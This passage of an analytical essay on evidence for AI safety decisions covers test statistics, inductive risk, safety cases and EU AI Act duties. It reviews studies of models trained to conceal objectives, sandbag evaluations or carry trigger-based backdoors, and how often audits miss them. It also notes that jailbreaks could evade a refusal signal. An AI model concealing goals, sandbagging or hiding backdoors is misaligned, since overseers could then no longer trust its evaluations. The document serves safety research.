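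Forty-three runs were more than enough here because failures are much more informative than passes. If the true failure rate had been 0.1%, the chance of nine or more failures in 43 independent runs would have been less than one in a million billion. It would have taken about 3,000 runs without a failure to support a claim that the rate was no higher than 0.1%. Behavioural tests are therefore most useful for refuting safety claims. A model's awareness of being tested seldom excuses a bad result of this kind, because people were affected either way.

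Behavioural tests also scale. A developer can run the same million prompts on every new version of a model and compare the results, whereas analysts studying a single task in GPT-2 small could not agree on which layers mattered most. The tests apply to the whole product, including its search tools and filters, and outsiders can run them on models whose weights they can't inspect. Testers also don't need to have thought of the right mechanism, because a fault that no theory predicted can still show up as a wrong answer.

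Real use also provides behavioural evidence, and it avoids the problem of whether tests resemble real use. If a company releases an agent to a small group of customers and checks every action it takes, 3,000 uses without a failure support the 0.1% limit for customers and tasks of that kind. This is close to what Butler and Finelli call life testing, running a system under actual operating conditions. It is suitable for measuring the rate of harms that people can notice and tolerate a few times, such as a deleted file or a wrong refund, but not of harms such as sabotage of a power grid.

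## How strong the evidence about mechanisms must be for a safety decision

When a harm is too serious to let happen even once, a developer has to rely partly on evidence about how the system works. How strong that evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this is true of science in general. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to judge when it is strong enough to accept one, and that judgement depends on the consequences of being wrong. A claim that a drug is free of a lethal toxin needs more support than a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

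### A threshold from the costs

Suppose a company will release a system if it accepts a certain safety claim. Compared with not releasing it, the company gains B if the claim is true and loses L if it is false. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the expected gain from releasing is:

pB − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when:

p > L/(L + B)

If the harm from a mistake equals the benefit from a success, the threshold is 0.5. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.99. In the sorting example, the probability of insertion sort was 0.84 after two tests, which is high enough only if the harm is less than about five times the benefit.

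Someone who starts at even odds and wants to reach a probability of 0.99 needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99. The search of the sorting network's activations had a ratio of 4.5. Three independent tests of that quality would give a ratio of 91, which is slightly too low. Overlooked explanations also matter a lot when the threshold is high. An analyst who sees a 2% chance that the claim is false for a reason nobody has listed can't go above 0.98, however the tests turn out.

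The formula requires measuring B and L on one scale, which is hard when B is revenue and L is lives. The result also depends on whose losses count, so a company that keeps the profit while other people bear most of the harm will calculate a threshold that is too low for everyone else.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), explained why reporting and deciding are hard to separate. Pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline and they had to classify them one way or the other. Counting borderline cases as tumours makes regulators more likely to ban a harmless dose, and counting them as healthy makes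 regulators more likely to allow a harmful one. An analyst of language models faces the same choice when a model partly answers a dangerous request and the analyst has to decide whether to count the response as a refusal.

### Four uses of internal evidence

The threshold applies to a decision, and evidence about a network's internals can contribute to several kinds of decision.

| Use | What a mistake costs | What the evidence must show |
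|---|---|---|
| Raising an alarm | An unnecessary investigation, or a missed fault if people rely on the alarm | The signal is more common when something is wrong |
| Choosing further tests | Some wasted tests | The proposed mechanism is plausible |
| Supporting one step of a safety argument | A gap that the other steps may not cover | The mechanism operates in the situations that the step covers |
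| Carrying the whole argument | The harm itself | No surviving rival would allow the harm |

Suppose the loss from an undetected fault is 200 times the loss from carrying out an investigation. Investigating is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault is above 1/200, or 0.5%, so an alarm can be useful even if it is usually wrong and doesn't identify a mechanism. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes language models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model switch to behaviour someone chose in advance. In this case, the triggers made the models continue English text in French or German. Features from a sparse autoencoder separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, so they would make a good alarm. They would not explain the switch well, because the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control it.

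Almost no evidence about mechanisms is strong enough to support a whole safety argument on its own. Compact proofs come closest, but the ones described earlier established only the accuracy of tiny networks.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The argument starts with a safety claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence.

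A company might claim that its AI agent for handling refunds will not leak customers' data. The company might argue that its tests resemble real use, that the agent doesn't behave better when it recognises a test, that a monitor catches most attempted leaks, and that nobody has changed the model since the tests. If the case needs all four claims, and each independently has a probability of 0.99, the probability that all four are true is about 0.96. To raise that to 0.99, each claim would need a probability of about 0.9975.

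A case can also contain separate arguments that are each sufficient. The company could add that the agent has no access to stored data, so it couldn't leak any even if it tried. If each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and they fail independently, both are wrong only 1% of the time. The gain depends on that independence, as it did with the separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested.

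In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause harm, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could cause harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. Interpretability would mainly support the third kind. The same year, Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a set of hypothetical arguments about future models, one of which would rely on mechanistic interpretability.

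Internal evidence already has a limited role. Anthropic used readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states to estimate how often recognising a test had influenced the model's choices. Most safety cases built on testing would need evidence on this point. To judge how far a safety case can rely on such an estimate, the developer has to know how often the method is right.

### Searching for faults that researchers planted

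A search that finds no hidden faults is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found a fault if there were one. Researchers measure this by training faults into models and asking others to find them. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek reward and conceal that it was doing so. They gave it to four teams who didn't know what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, whereas the fourth could only talk to the model. Since the successful teams also studied the training data and the model's behaviour, their success doesn't show how much the tools for examining its internals contributed. One model is also too few to estimate a detection rate.

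Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They made four versions of each behaviour by planting it with either example conversations or documents describing it, then using a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

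| Tools the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all behavioural. Internal tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the five internal tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, the internal tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering for honesty did harm because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then pursued these false leads.

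In one case, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. It revealed features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about AI policy and discover that the model was biased against regulating AI. But two of the behavioural tools exposed this bias in 15 runs out of 16. An agent may also see the right evidence and not understand it. Features about the input and output formats of programming problems suggested that a model faked solutions to pass tests, but agents only asked generic questions about coding.

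These success rates come only from models with a planted behaviour, so they don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test, for example by deliberately giving wrong answers. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, of which two sandbagged and three had only harmless oddities. To win under rules fixed in advance, a second team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every sound model.

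After 160 hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the second team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and flagged all three sound ones. After another 80 hours, in which it could also retrain the models, it classified two correctly. The probes had correctly indicated sandbagging in one model but had also given false positives. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few to estimate error rates, and the first team had been trying to mislead the second. Even so, a developer would have no reason to trust warnings from an audit that flagged every sound model.

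More encouragingly, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagger in the exercise. It sometimes improved the sound models too, so it was an imperfect way to detect sandbagging, but a developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to detect sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution. It is much easier to justify than a diagnosis, because retraining a copy of a sound model by mistake does little harm.

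Detection rates can be higher when the fault is narrower. A Microsoft scanner for backdoors with fixed outputs caught 36 of 41 planted cases and flagged none of 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). By the formula for tests without a failure, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The scanner works partly by letting a model generate text freely to see whether it reproduces a memorised trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this step alone on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. Another method, *ToxScreen* (2026), tests candidate trigger words. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 cases, but ordinary words sometimes had the same effect as a trigger, so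 a high score didn't always mean a backdoor.

The detection rate determines how reassuring a clean result is. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model has no hidden fault, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the audit finds 58% of faults, the developer should now be about 95.5% sure. If it finds 22%, the average across tools on the hardest kind of model in *AuditBench*, the developer should be 92% sure. For the developer to be 99% sure, the audit would have to find about 91% of faults.

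### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

These calculations also assume that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easy it is to find. They trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when military topics came up. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often.

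One tool Szablewski and colleagues used was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An AI investigator using it identified the model's quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers then trained new "student" models on the outputs of the first ones. The students displayed the quirks as often as their teachers did, but the investigator identified the quirk only 16.3% of the time. The rate was 10.8% for the most realistic of the seven methods of training in a quirk, in which the researchers built it into a stage of the model's original training. The usual methods therefore seem to make hidden behaviours too easy to find, perhaps because the unusual style of the training texts leaves detectable traces in the activations.

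But planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find, because narrow training can damage a model (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026, *How to train your model organism*). Some models in one published collection had learned to give one-word decisions and could no longer explain them. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 models from that collection more gently, with the same hidden rules. They tested the models with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle of a network into the words they would produce at the end. It worked better the more a model's general knowledge and conversation had recovered. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general abilities. None of the eleven earlier projects that Wang and colleagues reviewed had fully reported whether its models could still hold an ordinary conversation.

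The two findings are compatible because one concerns traces that planting leaves behind and the other concerns damage. Together they mean that developers can't adjust a detection rate measured on planted faults to fit natural ones simply by lowering it. The link with damage was clear for the logit lens, and other tools may respond differently. Szablewski and colleagues also found that their tools generally worked best when they could compare a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. A developer looking for a fault that arose gradually in training may have no such version. For a safety decision, the detection rate on the most realistic and hardest planted cases is a more cautious figure than the average over all planted cases.

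### What the EU AI Act asks for

A company might also need to explain its system for legal reasons. Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's text, requires their technical documentation to include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices, the testing procedures with signed and dated reports, and the system's capabilities, limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes. The provider must also assess the technical measures that help users interpret the system's outputs.

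Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of such evidence. But the text doesn't mention circuits, activations or weights, and most of the list concerns design, testing and oversight. A provider could plausibly describe the "general logic" by explaining the system's architecture and what it was trained to do. If the provider also submits a circuit, regulators have reason to ask how many other analyses would have given the same answer, because the flip rate in Mahale's study was high.

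*Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, gives people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system a separate right to ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, but not critical infrastructure. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively, which a list of attention heads would do little to help a rejected loan applicant do.

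The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force in July 2026, changed the dates. Under the amended *Article 113*, the documentation duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the wording of Annex IV stayed the same. Article 86 was not postponed, so on the face of the text it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear how much anyone can claim under Article 86 before December 2027.

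### Whether safety requires an account of the mechanism

The law doesn't specify how much a developer needs to understand, and researchers disagree about it. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that safety in high-stakes uses requires understanding how the whole system is organised. Nobody can test every input, the paper argues, so people need to know how a system's parts work together to anticipate what it will do in new situations. Its example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Sticking a label with the word "phone" on an apple could make CLIP misclassify it. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and makes it predictable.

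Researchers confirmed that certain neurons in an image classifier detect curves. They used artificial curves in different colours and fills to rule out the possibility that the neurons only recognised a few particular curved objects. They then set the weights of a similar circuit by hand and found that it responded in much the same way.

These examples support a weaker conclusion than the one Kästner and Crook draw. A tester who knows about CLIP's neurons has a reason to try objects with labels on them, but someone could have thought of that behavioural test without looking inside. The curve circuit is one of many in the early layers of one network, and understanding it doesn't establish how the whole network works. Kästner and Crook accept that the research is expensive, that it may be worth the cost only when the stakes are high, and that it can't precisely predict a system's effects on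 society. They don't ask for an explanation of every parameter. They think the slowness of the work could even be an advantage, because requiring an explanation before release would give politicians time to react.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) takes the opposite view. It compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. A model's weights can fill a terabyte, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out the rare cases where simple rules fail, which are often the cases in which accidents happen. The article also cites the poor record of interpretability methods. One method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same results after researchers randomised some of a network's layers. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful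 intent in users' messages.

The objection about rare cases is a good reason not to base a whole safety argument on a short explanation. It is a much weaker objection to using one to raise an alarm or choose a test, because an incomplete explanation can still point to a real problem. The article recommends representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and which its author has helped develop. But a claim that such a pattern represents honesty is also a claim about a network's internals, so it needs the same controls. Steering models towards honesty was also the least successful tool in *AuditBench*.

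A third group uses interpretability only where it outperforms simpler methods. Barez and colleagues call this pragmatic interpretability and contrast it with an ambitious kind that aims at complete understanding. They also list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of the field. The pragmatic position best fits the results of tests with planted faults, which show that tools for examining a model's internals sometimes help but often don't.

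Comparing average scores can be misleading, though, because a weaker tool may find faults that a stronger one misses. In *AuditBench*, giving the agent the standard audit transcripts lowered its overall success, but raised the number of runs in which it identified a model that deferred to users' mistakes from 17 to 41 out of 64. An internal tool that finds 20% of faults would be worth adding to a behavioural one that finds 58% if most of the faults it found were ones the behavioural tool missed. Developers should therefore test both tools on the same models and measure how many more faults they find together than the behavioural tool finds alone.

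### An assessment of a claim about refusals

This example and its numbers are invented. A company runs a chatbot, and a second model checks every answer before the user sees it. The chatbot refused all 3,000 harmful requests in a test, and the company wants to save money by removing the checker. It estimates that if removing the checker proved a mistake, it would cost 99 times as much as the removal would save, so the company needs to be 99% sure that the chatbot will also refuse new harmful requests. An analyst supports the plan by claiming that the chatbot refuses because it represents the harm an answer could do, not because of surface wording.

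The analyst first splits the claim into a formal description and a physical interpretation. In the formal description, the chatbot computes a number h, which rises with the harm an answer could do, and refuses if h is above a limit. In the physical interpretation, h is the strength of one direction in the activations of layer 18, at the last word of the request. The analyst found this direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful requests with similar wording. Because no optimiser searched for a direction that would change the answer, this direction is less likely to work through a dormant pathway.

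Three other mechanisms could explain the 3,000 passed tests. The chatbot might react to alarming words such as "kill". It might refuse to discuss dangerous topics such as poisons and weapons, whatever the purpose. Or it might respond to both harm and topic. The tests can't distinguish these mechanisms if most of the requests were harmful, used alarming words and concerned dangerous topics.

The analyst therefore writes three sets of 100 new requests and records in advance what each mechanism predicts. The analyst also decides in advance to count a partial answer as an answer, because the company is worried about harmful answers.

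| Requests | If harm matters | If wording matters | If topic matters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in plain words, on an ordinary topic ("How can I read my wife's messages without her noticing?") | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Refused 100 |
| Harmless, with alarming words ("How do I kill a frozen program?") | Answers | Refuses | Answers | Refused 5 |
| Harmless, in plain words, on a dangerous topic ("Which garden plants are bad for dogs?") | Answers | Answers | Refuses | Refused 38 |

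The first row is strong evidence against explaining the chatbot's behaviour by wording alone or by topic alone. Harm alone does not easily explain the third row. Either topic also contributes, or the chatbot overestimates the harm in some innocent questions.

To test the physical interpretation, the analyst takes harmless requests on ordinary topics and overwrites h with its value on other requests.

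| What the analyst patches in | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| h from a harmful request on the same topic | 74% |
| h from another harmless request on the same topic | 3% |
| h from a harmless request on a dangerous topic | 29% |
| A random direction from a harmful request on the same topic | 2% |
| The whole layer 18 state from a harmful request on the same topic | 81% |

The second row shows that the direction affects refusals, and the controls in the third and fifth rows make it unlikely that just any disturbance would have the same effect. Patching the direction also has no larger an effect than patching the whole state, as expected if the patch uses the network's own signal. But if h tracked only harm, and the chatbot judged harm correctly, patching in a value from a harmless request on a dangerous topic should have changed almost nothing.

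Two further results limit the claim. When the analyst removes the direction, the chatbot still refuses 35% of harmful requests, so something else also produces refusals. When the analyst repeats the study with 24 reasonable combinations of layers, prompts and replacement values, 17 point mainly to harm and seven mainly to topic. The most common conclusion therefore holds in 71% of the combinations, which would fail even the loosest version of Mahale's filing rule. As a check on the method, the analyst runs the same procedure for an irrelevant property, whether a request mentions a month. Patching the direction for that property has no effect on refusals.

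The evidence covers only single English requests of the kinds tested, made to this version of the chatbot. It doesn't cover jailbreaks. A jailbreak that disguises the harm in a request could keep h low, and would then get past both the refusal and an alarm based on h.

The analyst's verdict has several parts:

- The chatbot does not refuse because of wording alone. This is well supported for the tested kinds of request.
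- The direction in layer 18 affects refusals. This is also well supported.
- The direction represents harm and nothing else. The analyst gives this a probability of 0.4, because a mixture of harm and topic fits the results at least as well.
- The chatbot will refuse harmful requests outside the tested kinds. The mechanism gives little support for this, because part of the refusal behaviour is still unexplained.

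The company keeps the checker. The exact probability hardly matters here, since 0.2 and 0.8 are both far below 0.99. The company can still use h as an extra alarm, because a false alarm only leads to a second look at an answer. It can also use the finding to choose its next tests, which should be requests on ordinary topics that are harmful in ways that are hard to see from the text. Even if h tracks harm, it may stay low on these requests, and a tendency to avoid dangerous topics would not stop the chatbot from answering them. If the chatbot answers several of them, the company will have a reason to keep the checker whichever mechanism is right.
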